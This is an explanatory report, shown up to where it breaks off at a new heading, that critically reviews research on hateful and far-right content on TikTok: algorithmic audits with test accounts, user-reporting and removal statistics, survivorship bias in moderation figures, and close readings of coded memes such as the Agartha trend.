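Researchers open a new account, give it an age and a location, and choose a behaviour to test, such as watching every football video to the end and skipping the rest. A person or a bot (a program that scrolls by itself) then uses the account this way for hours or weeks while the team records what TikTok recommends. Human coders or an AI model sort the videos into categories. The team also runs a control account through the same steps without the tested behaviour, to compare the two feeds.

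What a test account is shown depends heavily on which videos it spends longest watching. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated several earlier tests and found that watch time influenced later recommendations more than liking or following did. The earlier studies had found that following had the most influence. When the team requested its bots' data from TikTok under EU privacy law, the records included the videos the bots had watched but, for most accounts, not their likes and follows. Bots that use TikTok's website may therefore fail to send those signals, which may explain part of the difference.

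The number of accounts matters too. When Mosnar and colleagues had two bots do exactly the same things at the same time, the hashtags in their feeds were only about 10% alike. In a test with one account and one control, a large difference between the feeds could therefore be noise. Collecting more videos from the same few accounts hardly helps, because videos in one feed tend to resemble one another. The usual correction is

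effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of videos, m is the number per account, and ρ measures how alike the videos within an account are, from 0 (no more alike than videos from different accounts) to 1 (all the same). If 20 accounts collect 350 videos each and ρ is 0.05, the 7,000 videos contain about as much information as 380 unrelated ones. Doubling the number of accounts would raise this to 760, but doubling the videos per account would raise it only to 390.

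Tests also go out of date, since TikTok keeps changing its system and users keep posting new material. They are hard to run for long because TikTok bans bots. It banned five of the team's bots during the tests and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up.

### Ten invented fifteen-year-olds

ISD's *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026), published on 5 May with the Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, used ten accounts posing as British 15-year-olds, five boys and five girls. Analysts opened the accounts in September 2025 and trained each one by hand in six 15-minute sessions. They began with ordinary teenage material, such as videos about exams. In the second and fourth sessions, they searched for topics that suited the persona and watched the top three results for each. The two control accounts had no search terms.

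| Interest | Accounts | When antisemitic material appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and the Palestinians, neutral | 2 | among the quickest, but no time given |
| Left-wing politics | 2 | sixth session, for one account |
| Right-wing politics | 2 | no time given |
| Male lifestyle influencers | 1 | fifth session |
| Far right | 1 | second session, in search results |
| None (controls) | 2 | no time given |

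A bot then used each account for 15 minutes a day for two weeks. It watched a video for at least a minute if the description resembled a list of about ten words, and otherwise swiped past it. The bot watched more than 5,500 videos in total, an average of about 550 per account. ISD does not give the number for each account.

After about an hour, the account interested in male lifestyle influencers began receiving conspiracy theories about Jewish bankers. In its last training session, TikTok recommended neo-Nazi codes and four videos that supported Hitler and denied or celebrated the Holocaust. One left-wing account, trained on subjects such as climate protests and refugees, received pro-Palestinian videos without searching for them, then videos praising Iran's military. In the sixth session, it received claims about a secret Zionist government and speeches by a former Hamas spokesman. The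 far-right account's result is the least surprising because its search terms included antisemitic codes.

*Amplifying Antisemitism* doesn't give the number of antisemitic TikTok videos, so nobody can calculate their share of the feeds. The times it reports are a poor substitute, because a team that reports its fastest accounts will often have an alarmingly short time to report even if such videos are rare. If a share p of the videos in a feed is antisemitic, the chance of seeing at least one among n videos is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 200 videos an hour and a share of one in 1,000, a single account would have an 18% chance of seeing one in its first hour, and the chance that at least one of ten accounts would do so is 86%.

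The four Hitler videos are stronger evidence. At a rate of one in 1,000, four would appear by chance in fewer than one in a million 15-minute sessions, so that feed had clearly become specialised. It is less clear how much of this was due to the system and how much to the analysts. They watched "relevant" videos to the end and copied links to the most relevant ones, partly to prompt the algorithm further. If an analyst looking for antisemitism lingered on the first example, that could have led TikTok to recommend another. The bot's word lists had a similar problem, because the analysts chose the words from videos that the accounts had already collected. If a feed had drifted towards conspiracy theories during training, words taken from its videos could have kept it there.

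ISD also found that users without an interest in politics were much less likely to receive antisemitic videos. ISD's short notice about the study, *Recommendation systems and the rapid exposure to antisemitism online* (2026), nevertheless calls exposure "effectively unavoidable" even without searching, although eight of the ten accounts had searched for something.

ISD used a different method to compare TikTok with Rumble, a Canadian video site popular with right-wing users. Visitors to Rumble do not need an account, so ISD created no teenage test accounts there. It collected 4,412 videos that the site had featured as "Editor's Picks" between January and July 2025, used keywords to select about 250 of them, and had an AI model read the transcripts. Analysts then checked the passages, from 17 videos, that the model had marked as possibly antisemitic. ISD concluded that antisemitism was more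 overt on Rumble, where hosts used slurs in broadcasts lasting hours, while TikTok's recommendations became more extreme in stages.

The difference in tone is believable, but ISD did not show that Rumble recommends more antisemitism than TikTok. Those 17 videos are 0.4% of the Editor's Picks, although the keywords may have missed others. There is no equivalent figure for TikTok.

### Audits that judge every video

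Two audits that share an author, Francesco Pierri of the Politecnico di Milano, do report the share of videos that were harmful, but they count harmful content of all kinds. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (September 2025) used ten Italian accounts with an age of 13 and ten with an age just over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos over four days. The language model GPT-4o labelled fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful in most feeds, with a median of 2.3% for the youth accounts and 3.4% for the adult accounts. In two youth accounts, the shares were about 14% and 25%. If the other youth accounts were all near the median, these two received roughly two thirds of the harmful videos in that group. Twenty accounts are too few to establish whether TikTok protects 13-year-olds better than adults.

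For searches, the shares were 27.9% for the youth account and 28.4% for the adult account. The search terms covered dieting, dangerous challenges, nudity, sex, violence, gambling and drugs. None was about hate, so the 28% doesn't indicate how much hate a search would find.

GPT-4o read only the descriptions of the videos, and a manual check suggests that it missed most of the harmful ones. Three Italian speakers watched 100 of the videos, half of them from searches, and judged 41 harmful. If the model flagged videos in this sample at the same rate as in the full collection, it flagged at most 19. Its precision was 59%, so about 11 of those flags would have been correct, and it would have missed around 30 of the 41 harmful videos.

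The 2026 audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, gave a newer model eight still frames from each video as well as the text. In feeds that the accounts only scrolled through, the model classified 27.9% of videos as harmful for Italian 13-year-olds and 48.6% for Italian 19-year-olds. The roughly tenfold increase over the earlier results is probably due more to the model having images than to a change in TikTok's feeds over a few months. Sexually suggestive content, which can be apparent only in the images, was the largest category in every country and age group. The model's agreement with human coders was still modest, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.17 when it had only text.

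In the 2026 audit, 35–56% of search results in France, Italy and Sweden were harmful, but the level of harmful content in the feeds returned to what it had been before the searches. The accounts skipped each video in their feeds within about a second, so TikTok had little sign of what interested them. A teenager who watched the search results might have had a different feed afterwards.

### What search returns for a slur

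About two thirds of German TikTok users regularly search the app, according to a survey cited in *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025). In *Recommending Hate*, a study for ISD, Matlach, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested what TikTok returns for hateful search terms. In July and August 2024 they searched for 12 slurs aimed at Black, Romani and Arab or Muslim women, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian, and coded the first 25 results for each.

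Only 10 of the 300 results contained the full search phrase in the video, its description or the top comments. Five of those were openly hateful, three were unrelated to the slur and two criticised it. More troublingly, 197 videos, almost two thirds of the results, showed people who appeared to belong to the targeted group. Most of them had presumably posted something ordinary, but TikTok showed their videos to users who searched for an insult.

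Matlach and colleagues could partly explain the matches. Some of the search words appeared in 118 videos. In Hungary, for example, some Romani people use a word for themselves that others consider derogatory, so a search that combined it with a sexist slur found Romani users, mostly women. In other cases, TikTok seemed to have translated a word or corrected its spelling. The text of 62 results had no visible connection to the search, which suggests that the system also uses labels that outsiders cannot see.

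The study had no control searches. A neutral search for Romani women might have returned many of the same people, which would mean that TikTok was ignoring the insulting part of the phrase. That would still be a fault, and TikTok could fix it by blocking the phrase. But the 197 videos are not all examples of hate, and quoting "two thirds" as the share of hateful search results misreads the study.

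### Party videos before German elections

Several audits have examined Germany's far-right party, the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Researchers at the University of Potsdam ran 268 invented profiles aged 21 to 25 on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X before the federal election of February 2025. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung summarized their study in *Demokratie im Feed* (2025), which reports that 120,605 of 2.6 million videos, or 4.6%, were political. The English version, *Democracy in the feed*, reports that the AfD's hashtag appeared in 40–50% of the political posts, and that no other party's appeared in more than 25%.

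Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) reports a test that found a larger imbalance, in which nearly three quarters of the partisan content that TikTok and X recommended to the test accounts favoured the AfD. Tubefilter's *Is TikTok pushing young voters towards the far-right?* (2024) describes a similar pattern in search. In a study by AI Forensics and Interface, a German think tank, about a quarter of young people searching for one party received suggestions about others, most often the AfD.

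Users may post more about the AfD than about other parties, so these results do not by themselves show that TikTok's algorithm favours it. In *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected 743,588 German posts from around the same election through the Research API and found that 42.6% mentioned the AfD, compared with 14.4% for the next most common party, the conservative CDU/CSU. Recommending political posts at random would therefore have produced an AfD share close to the one in the Potsdam feeds. Most of the party's visibility came from ordinary users, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*.

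Some posts that mention the AfD are attacks on it, and a campaign video may contain nothing hateful. So these audits measure how visible a party is, and researchers would need a second round of coding to measure hate.

### Feeds that real users donate

EU privacy law lets TikTok users request a copy of their data, including a list of the videos they have watched, and give it to researchers. Because this list reflects years of one person's habits instead of a test account's script, it comes closest to what people see.

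In the largest German collection, 681 people donated their TikTok histories around the 2025 election. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politics on TikTok* found that only 3.7% of the videos in the average feed had a political hashtag. About 80% of the donors supported the Greens or the Left Party, and they rarely saw videos from AfD accounts. The study did not measure hateful content, and it had too few right-wing donors to show much about far-right feeds.

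*What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a study by Analysis & Numbers for Denmark's Ministry of Digitalisation, comes closest to measuring hate in real feeds. It used 97 donated TikTok histories and estimated that about 2% of the videos were potentially harmful, meaning explicitly violent or discriminatory. The share of hateful videos must be smaller unless nearly all the harmful ones were discriminatory. Still, the most active tenth of users watched an average of 895 videos a day, which at a 2% rate would include about 18 potentially harmful ones.

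The donors volunteered their viewing histories, often through schools and youth networks, and someone who watches a lot of neo-Nazi videos is unlikely to do so. The 2% is also an average, so a few people's feeds could still be full of such material. Donated histories contain links to videos, so researchers may be unable to watch and code any that have since been deleted.

### Does the feed lead people to extremism?

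The claim that it does combines several others. One is that TikTok recommends hateful videos to people who have not searched for them, which tests with new accounts have shown. Another, which Weimann and Masri suspected in 2021, is that watching such videos leads TikTok to recommend more of them. This is consistent with the importance of watch time in TikTok's recommendations and with the results of NazTok's small feed test.

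Studies of misogyny have had similar results. Researchers at Dublin City University set up ten test accounts on blank phones, five of them on TikTok, and found that every male account was shown anti-feminist or other extremist content, whether or not the researchers had sought it out. An algorithmic modelling study by University College London and the University of Kent found that misogynistic content in TikTok feeds rose fourfold in five days.

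The stronger claim, which *Amplifying Antisemitism* calls "spirals of hate", is that the system moves people from mild to increasingly extreme material. The evidence for this is mixed. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts in the United States. In one part of the study, eight accounts for each of four topics began by watching, liking and bookmarking 25 videos on that topic. For the next 15 days, they did the same with any video on that topic or on cooking that appeared in their feeds.

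| Starting topic | Videos on that topic in the feeds of all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds for the first three topics. Political videos remained common, and accounts that watched only one side continued to receive mostly that side, with no trend over time. This is evidence that TikTok does not steer every user towards conspiracy theories. But the accounts had another interest that the system could satisfy, and a teenager absorbed in one subject may not. The coding also recorded only which side a video supported, so a feed could have moved from ordinary conservatism to white nationalism without any change in the figures.

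Pecher and colleagues also summarise earlier audits that disagree with theirs and with one another. One, from the 2024 American election, found that TikTok pushed even left-leaning accounts towards right-leaning videos. Another found that existing users mostly received more videos that matched their own politics. Differences in dates, starting videos and behaviour could explain much of the disagreement.

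Test accounts cannot show how the videos affect people. A bot follows its rule throughout the experiment, while a person may get bored, feel disgusted, argue in the comments or stop watching. People also come to TikTok with existing opinions and friends. If somebody with racist views watches racist videos and is shown more, the feed has responded to those views and may also have strengthened them, but a record of the feed cannot show whether it did. To find out, researchers would have to follow real people's feeds and beliefs over time, preferably while changing some of the recommendations at random.

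The removal figures that TikTok cited in reply to NazTok do not show which videos it recommended before removing them. The Holocaust-distorting videos shown to ISD's fictional teenage accounts had an average of about 31,000 likes, and TikTok removed them only after ISD had collected them.

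## What TikTok removes

TikTok reports that nearly all its video removals happen before any user complains. Campaign groups that report hateful posts often find them still online weeks later. Both can be true, because the groups can report only posts that TikTok has not already removed.

### What happens when people report posts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, collected 714 antisemitic posts from five platforms in May and June 2021 and reported them through the platforms' ordinary user reporting tools. The platforms took no action on 84% of them, according to CCDH's *Failure to Protect*.

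The test included 119 TikTok posts, which had reached 2.1 million people. TikTok removed 22 of them (18.5%). Belltower.News' *Antisemitism in the Digital Age Case Study* (2021) gives a deletion rate of 13.5%, apparently because it lists separately the 5% of cases in which TikTok removed the whole account. YouTube acted on 11 of 52 posts (21.2%), according to The Times of Israel's *Top social media platforms fail to act on reported antisemitism, study finds*, but the samples are too small to show that it did better than TikTok.

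The result of a reporting test also depends on how long the testers wait for the platform to act. ADL's *Online Antisemitism* describes a 2024 test of several platforms in which the testers counted only responses that came within seven days of an ordinary user's report. With that cut-off, ISD would have recorded at most 15 of the 23 bans in its NazTok test.

TikTok has done better in more recent tests. StopAntisemitism, a nonprofit, sent weekly reports to TikTok, X and Instagram's owner Meta from July 2025 to July 2026, with an average of five posts from each account. The Jewish Press' *Report Finds TikTok Has Best Response to Antisemitism, Then Instagram, X* (2026) says TikTok removed 24 of 49 accounts (49%), compared with 12 of 36 on Instagram (33%) and 5 of 41 on X (12%). Chance could explain TikTok's lead over Instagram, but not over X. TikTok also acted on 156 of 324 posts, but this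 includes restricting posts or stopping them from earning money, so it may have removed fewer than 156.

The World Jewish Congress asked Jewish community members across Europe to submit antisemitic posts through a special app, and received 754 valid reports between February 2025 and April 2026. When researchers checked the posts in May 2026, 81.3% were still online, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*. TikTok was the exception, with 64.4% of about 73 posts gone. It accounted for a tenth of the posts but a third of the removals, and without it the share removed would fall from 19% to 14%.

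The European Union ran its own test in November and December 2025, under a code of conduct that TikTok and other companies have signed. Public bodies and nonprofits with expertise in hate speech reported posts they considered illegal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), TikTok removed 83.8% of posts reported through designated channels and 67.7% of those reported through ordinary ones. The removal rate for all platforms was 60.6%.

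| Test | TikTok posts | Longest possible wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, 2021 | 119 | about three months | 18.5% removed |
| StopAntisemitism, 2025–26 | 324 | about a year | 48% removed or restricted |
| World Jewish Congress, 2025–26 | about 73, not all reported to TikTok | about 16 months | 64.4% gone |
| European Union, 2025 | 241 valid reports | about six weeks | 67.7% or 83.8% removed, depending on the channel |

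*Monitoring Report 2026*, from INACH, an international network of groups that monitor online hate, puts TikTok's removal rate at about 62%. That is slightly higher than Facebook's rate and more than twice YouTube's.

Several groups using different methods all got better results, so TikTok has probably become more responsive since 2021, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Specialists who report illegal incitement give moderators easier decisions than CCDH did, because CCDH's sample included conspiracy theories, and the five platforms left up 89% of those. The EU result also leaves out a third of the 362 reports TikTok received. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) explains that platforms classified many reports as errors, often because the reporters had used the wrong channel.

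The definition used also affects removal rates. The World Jewish Congress used the IHRA definition of antisemitism, which includes comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis. Across the six platforms in its study, all 28 posts making that comparison were still up, while nearly 35% of posts inciting violence were gone. TikTok's rules against hate do not specifically mention such comparisons, so a group that reports many of them will record a low removal rate even if moderators apply the rules correctly.

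Appeals are an even less reliable guide. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed 1,400 decisions by platforms to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. People appeal when they think a platform has made a clear mistake, so the 70% is not the error rate for all reports. The figure also combines TikTok with other platforms.

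### Does reporting make a difference?

In a World Jewish Congress study, 70.6% of the TikTok posts that community members had reported to the platform were gone. Across all platforms, about 19% of reported posts were gone, compared with 18% of unreported ones, and the World Jewish Congress concluded that reporting hardly affects removal. But nine tenths of these posts were on platforms other than TikTok.

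The Jerusalem Post does not give the number of TikTok posts that members had reported, but with about 73 posts in total, the 70.6% of reported posts that had gone can only be 12 of 17, 24 of 34 or 36 of 51. The share of unreported posts that had gone must then be about 63%, 59% or 50%. The removal rate was therefore 8 to 21 percentage points higher for reported posts, but with so few posts, chance could explain any of these gaps.

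Members also chose which posts to report, and they may have chosen the worst. Other people could have reported the posts that members did not. A fairer test would collect the posts first, report a random half and compare the two halves.

At least half of the unreported TikTok posts disappeared anyway. TikTok may have found and removed them itself, or the people who posted them may have deleted them.

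### How many ordinary posts disappear

Ruiz and colleagues measured how often political posts disappear from TikTok. Their PoliTok-DE dataset contains posts from Germany's 2025 federal election and 195,373 posts from around the 2024 state election in Saxony. They requested the posts again months later and used TikTok's error codes to judge who had taken down the missing ones. For Saxony, they checked the same 102,953 posts three times.

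| Posts | Time after the election | Gone | Withdrawn by the user | Taken down by TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony | 1 month | 6.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Saxony | 3 months | 17.4% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Saxony | 4.5 months | 20.5% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Federal | 16 months | 39.7% | 26.7% | 13.0% |

If 40% of ordinary political posts disappear within 16 months, mostly because users withdraw them, some of the 64.4% in the World Jewish Congress reporting test probably disappeared for the same reason. TikTok may also have looked better than Facebook partly because its users delete more. Testers could separate moderation from this background loss by tracking harmless posts of the same age as the reported ones.

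Most of the missing posts were probably not hateful either. Annotators watched a sample of the deleted Saxony posts and judged that 20.5% conveyed intolerance, which Ruiz and colleagues define as denying others equal status and refusing to accept different views or cultures. The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two coders, was 0.48, below the 0.66 that its inventor recommends as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The annotators did not review surviving posts, so nobody can tell from this sample whether intolerant posts disappear more often than others.

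Posts mentioning the far-right AfD disappeared more often than other posts. The party appeared in 42.6% of all the federal election posts and 49.8% of the missing ones, so about 46% of posts mentioning it had disappeared, compared with 35% of the rest. TikTok may have removed more of them, or AfD supporters and critics may have deleted more of their own posts after the election.

### What the error codes mean

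Ruiz and colleagues attribute a rate of 13.0% to TikTok. TikTok reported removing between 0.7% and 0.9% of videos in each of the first three quarters of 2025, so the team concluded that the rate it found was 14 to 19 times as high.

The gap is even wider than that, because Ruiz and colleagues waited four days before collecting a post, so their data excluded anything TikTok removed on the first day. TikTok reported that about 94% of its removals happened within a day of posting. By its figures, only about one video in 2,000 is removed after the first day, and 13.0% is more than 200 times that rate. A difference this large suggests that the two figures measure different things, though political posts may attract more moderation than dance videos.

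*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because it sampled posts on every topic by guessing video IDs. TikTok returned an error code for more than half of the sampled posts that had once existed.

| Code | Share of all posts that had existed |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 23.21% |
| Visible only to the user | 23.01% |
| Under review | 7.41% |
| Failed an audit | 1.18% |

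The share of posts that failed an audit is close to the roughly 1% of videos that TikTok says it removes. The "under review" code is far more common. Ruiz and colleagues count both codes as action by TikTok, and by that standard TikTok would have taken down 7% to 9% of all posts in this random sample too. So most of the gap between 13.0% and TikTok's published rate probably comes from what the codes mean and has little to do with politics.

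One possible explanation is that TikTok often acts against whole accounts. In the German data, 87% of posts under review also had a code relating to the account. TikTok reports removed accounts separately from removed videos, and it is unclear whether its video total includes the videos on those accounts. Moderators may also restore some posts after a review.

The other codes are also hard to interpret. TikTok has not documented several of them, so Ruiz and colleagues inferred their meaning from which ones occurred together. Codes for deleted and private posts usually appeared alone, whereas codes for reviews and failed audits almost always came with others. Ruiz and colleagues counted posts from accounts that no longer exist as withdrawn by the user, but TikTok may have banned some of those users. Steel's team suspects that "visible only to the user" includes posts scheduled for later. If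 someone deletes a video after a warning from TikTok, the code may record only that the user deleted it.

Steel and colleagues inferred that users were responsible for most of the deletions, because 23% is far more than TikTok says it removes. This inference is reasonable for posts in general but may not hold for hateful posts, which are too rare to affect the total. A researcher who finds that 30 of 100 neo-Nazi videos have disappeared can report that they are unavailable, but usually can't say that TikTok removed them.

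EU law requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but the database does not publish the posts themselves, so researchers cannot match its entries to posts they have coded or check whether a decision was right. For example, one entry, DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details*, concerns a text that a user posted on 18 May 2026. It lists the category ("illegal or harmful speech") and the countries affected, and states that TikTok detected the text automatically.

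### TikTok's own figures

TikTok publishes an enforcement report every quarter. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) gives the worldwide figures for April to June 2026:

| | |
|---|---|
| Videos published | more than 42.2 billion |
| Videos removed | 188.3 million (0.4%) |
| Removed before any user reported them | 99.5% of removals |
| Removed within 24 hours of posting | 92.7% of removals |
| Restored after an appeal | 6.3 million |

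TikTok removed a similar number of videos in the previous quarter, 184 million, 94.4% of them within 24 hours, according to APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026).

These totals cover every rule, from nudity to fraud, and hate is a small part. If hateful behaviour still made up 2% of removals, as in early 2021, TikTok would have removed nearly four million hateful videos in the second quarter of 2026. This estimate is rough because the rules and detection systems have changed since 2021. *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, an online dataset compiled from the quarterly reports, includes removals by rule from the last quarter of 2025 onwards.

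In its first report under the EU code on hate speech, TikTok said it received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 and took a median of about three hours to act, according to Social Media Today. That median may include decisions to leave a post up, if TikTok counts those as action. TikTok also said that 96.3% of the content it removed was taken down before any user reported it.

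Of the hateful videos TikTok removed in the spring of 2021, 72.9% were taken down before anyone reported them, compared with 94.1% of all removed videos, according to TikTok's *Our continued fight against hate and harassment* (2021). TikTok explained that hate speech depends on context and is hard to detect. If the 96.3% refers to hate alone, the share of removed hateful videos that TikTok finds without user reports is now much higher than in 2021.

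But neither percentage measures how much hate TikTok misses. If TikTok removes 1,000 hateful videos, 963 of them before anyone reports them, the rate is 96.3% whether 10 or 100,000 other hateful videos stay up. The rate would also rise if users gave up on reporting, because fewer removals would follow a report.

The share of all videos that TikTok removes fell from 0.7–0.9% in most quarters of 2025 to about 0.4% in the spring of 2026. Users may be breaking the rules less often, or TikTok may be missing more violations. The American joint venture has also published its own enforcement data since the separation, so the figures for the two years may not cover the same users.

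### How many people saw the removed videos

TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) puts the share of rule-breaking content removed before anyone viewed it at more than 90%. TikTok (2021) reported a share of 87.5% for the spring of 2021, up from 81.8% in the previous quarter.

This is a better measure than the number of removals, because a video that nobody watched did little harm. But at 2026 volumes, the remaining 10% could be almost 19 million videos a quarter, and some may have had one view and others a million. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement* for the last quarter of 2023 shows how views were distributed among removed videos, though it leaves out every video that TikTok failed to remove.

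TikTok does not appear to publish the share of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube began publishing this figure, which it calls the violative view rate, in 2021. It takes a random sample of views and has reviewers check the videos, including ones its moderators missed. TikTok could do the same and report hate separately, though the results would depend on how well the reviewers applied its rules.

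### The posts that disappeared before anyone looked

TikTok reported that 93.0% of the videos it took down in the quarter of 2021 when CCDH ran its test were removed within a day. TikTok left up 81.5% of the posts in CCDH's test. The two figures are compatible because CCDH could collect only posts that were still online, which TikTok's moderation had already missed.

This is survivorship bias, drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that remain. It also affects O'Connor's figure in *Hatescape*, which happens to be 81.5% too.

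Suppose users post 10,000 videos that break the rules, and TikTok removes 9,000 of them within a day. A week later, researchers collect the other 1,000. After another month, 815 are still up, and the researchers correctly report that 81.5% of their sample is still up. But TikTok has removed 9,185 of the original 10,000 videos, or about 92%.

In general, if a share c of the videos goes before the researchers arrive and a share s of their sample survives, then

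share removed in the end = 1 − (1 − c) × s

With s fixed at 81.5%, the answer depends almost entirely on c:

| Removed before sampling (c) | Sample still live (s) | Removed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 59% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 92% |
| 99% | 81.5% | 99.2% |

The calculation assumes that TikTok caused every disappearance and that the researchers' sample was typical of what remained. Neither was certain in the real studies, so the true share is even harder to work out.

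The 92.7% in TikTok's latest report is the share of removed videos that TikTok took down within a day, so it can't stand in for c, which is the share of all rule-breaking videos taken down within a day. If TikTok removed only 3,000 of the 10,000 videos, 2,781 of them within a day, it could report 92.7%, but c would be about 28%. TikTok can't calculate c without estimating how many rule-breaking videos it has missed.

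For users, the videos that stay up matter most, because those are the ones people can watch. If TikTok removed 9,000 of 10,000 videos within a day, before anyone had watched them, and the remaining 1,000 got 500 views each, it would have removed 90% of the posts but prevented none of those 500,000 views. A low removal rate among posts that people can easily find is therefore a fair criticism of TikTok, even when it is weak evidence about moderation as a whole.

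Researchers could estimate part of c by sampling posts at random within minutes of upload, coding them and checking them again the next day. Steel's team started collecting weeks after the posts went up, which is too late for this. Even an immediate sample would miss videos that TikTok blocks before anyone can open them, and TikTok says most of its removals happen before the first view. To include those videos, researchers would need a random sample from TikTok's internal records, which vetted researchers can now apply for under EU law.

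## How picture, sound and text combine to carry hate

A TikTok post can be racist or antisemitic even if its caption, picture and song would each be harmless alone. Keyword searches miss such posts, and so do human coders who don't know the references. Some researchers therefore study a small number of posts closely instead of counting thousands. They can explain how a coded reference works, but not how common it is.

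### How a close reading works

Salhi and Goldhorn (2025), in *Memefication of antisemitism*, a chapter of the book *Imagery of Hate Online*, combined two methods. Online ethnography means spending time in an online community to learn its jokes and habits, as an anthropologist might in a village. Salhi and Goldhorn searched TikTok for catchphrases that antisemites use, then followed the hashtags, sounds and suggested searches they came across. Multimodal discourse analysis means recording what each channel of a post contributes and working out how the parts affect one another. They recorded four channels:

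- sound, such as songs, edited speeches and mocking accents
- text, including captions, comments and usernames
- pictures and video
- emojis and other symbols

In one popular format, users posted supposedly Jewish versions of everyday objects. The picture showed a stereotype about money, and the Jewish folk song "Hava Nagila" made clear that the joke was about Jews. One such post had more than 137,000 likes. Salhi and Goldhorn also found several users each posting part of a catchphrase in the comments, which a coder who judged each comment separately would have missed.

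Salhi and Goldhorn write that antisemitic content "thrives" on TikTok, but they searched for it using antisemitic catchphrases and do not report how many posts they read. They also argue that memes make hatred seem ordinary. This is plausible, but they studied the memes without measuring their effect on viewers.

Ozduzen, Ferenczi and Holmes (2024), in *‘Let us teach our children’*, applied a similar method to far-right videos in Britain. They first tried two hashtags associated with far-right movements, but TikTok had banned both, so they used patriotic phrases instead. They looked for users who repeatedly posted far-right material under those phrases and chose four videos with more than 30,000 views each.

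The maker of one video praises legal immigrants in the caption. The on-screen text is a question about why the maker supports Brexit and stricter borders, and a line from a pop song, "I remember when", plays in a loop. The maker then shows news footage of Islamist terrorist attacks in Britain and, between two of the attacks, a clip of people in an inflatable boat. The parts present refugees as terrorists only when combined, because the footage then serves as the answer to the question and the boat appears among the attacks.

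The comments support this reading. One of the most popular was "Europe for europeans!", and the video's maker liked a comment from someone who wanted the far-right activist Tommy Robinson in parliament. But the video had about 400 comments and 32,000 views, so commenters were a small and probably unusually committed part of the audience.

Another video is harder to judge. Its maker responds to the claim that white Britons have no culture by showing pictures of tea, football, James Bond, a Spitfire and a map of the British Empire. Ozduzen and colleagues see in it a white, Christian idea of Britishness that excludes everyone else, but some viewers may have seen ordinary patriotism. The same user posted the video about refugees, which supports the harsher reading. Using a person's other posts as context is sensible, but the argument becomes circular if researchers call a video far-right because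 of who posted it and then use it as evidence of what far-right videos look like.

### The Agartha trend, part by part

The hollow-earth memes that were so prominent in the VOX-Pol study are known as the "Agartha" trend, after their mythical Aryan civilisation. Risius and David, in *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok*, analysed a network of more than 43,000 videos related to the trend. A post that combines several elements from the two studies might look like this:

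| Channel | What the post contains | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | an AI-generated muscular man underground, holding a white can of Monster energy drink | fantasy art and a popular meme about the drink |
| Sound | "Down Under" by Men at Work | a 1980s hit about Australia |
| On-screen text | the number 271 | a house number, a price or a score |
| Hashtags | one for Agartha and one for gym videos | an old legend and a hobby |

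The number comes from a historical document that compiled death certificates from some Nazi concentration camps. Holocaust deniers present this partial count as the total, falsely claiming that 271,000 Jews were killed rather than about six million. Someone who knows this will recognise the post as a joke that minimises the Holocaust, while other viewers will see only a strong man with a drink.

One way to test this reading is to change one part at a time. If the man held a cup of tea instead, the post would still minimise the Holocaust. If the number were 272, the racist myth would remain but the reference to the Holocaust would be gone. In a video about house prices, the number would give no reason for suspicion. The ADL likewise advises against treating such numbers as hateful without a clear extremist connection.

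The number conveys the denial, and the Aryan myth shows which meaning of the number applies. The can and the song add almost nothing to the denial, but they make the post funny, mark it as part of the trend and help it reach people who like the drink or the tune.

Analysts can also check an interpretation against other posts, since someone who has seen only one vague post might be imagining a connection. VOX-Pol describes a post with a road sign that gives the distances to Auschwitz, Valhalla and Agartha, next to the number 271. Because it names Auschwitz, the post supports the same interpretation of vaguer posts that combine the number with Agartha.

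Most Agartha videos probably don't contain this message. Risius and David found the number in "hundreds" of their videos, which is at most about 2% of 43,000, although they may have missed some. The myth is racist even without the number. Cody Zoschak, the ISD analyst, told The Atlantic that the meme comes from "a racist, anti-Semitic community", according to ISD's *New viral meme draws from Nazi conspiracy theories* (2026). Some makers also show a swastika for a fraction of a second, which a coder watching at normal speed could easily miss.

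Risius and David also report that about 87% of the links between Agartha videos and other parts of TikTok run through ordinary hashtags, such as gaming and fitness ones. They suggest that extremists may use these hashtags deliberately to reach new audiences. Some surely do, but a teenager who adds popular hashtags to every video would produce the same pattern.

### Two songs before the German state elections

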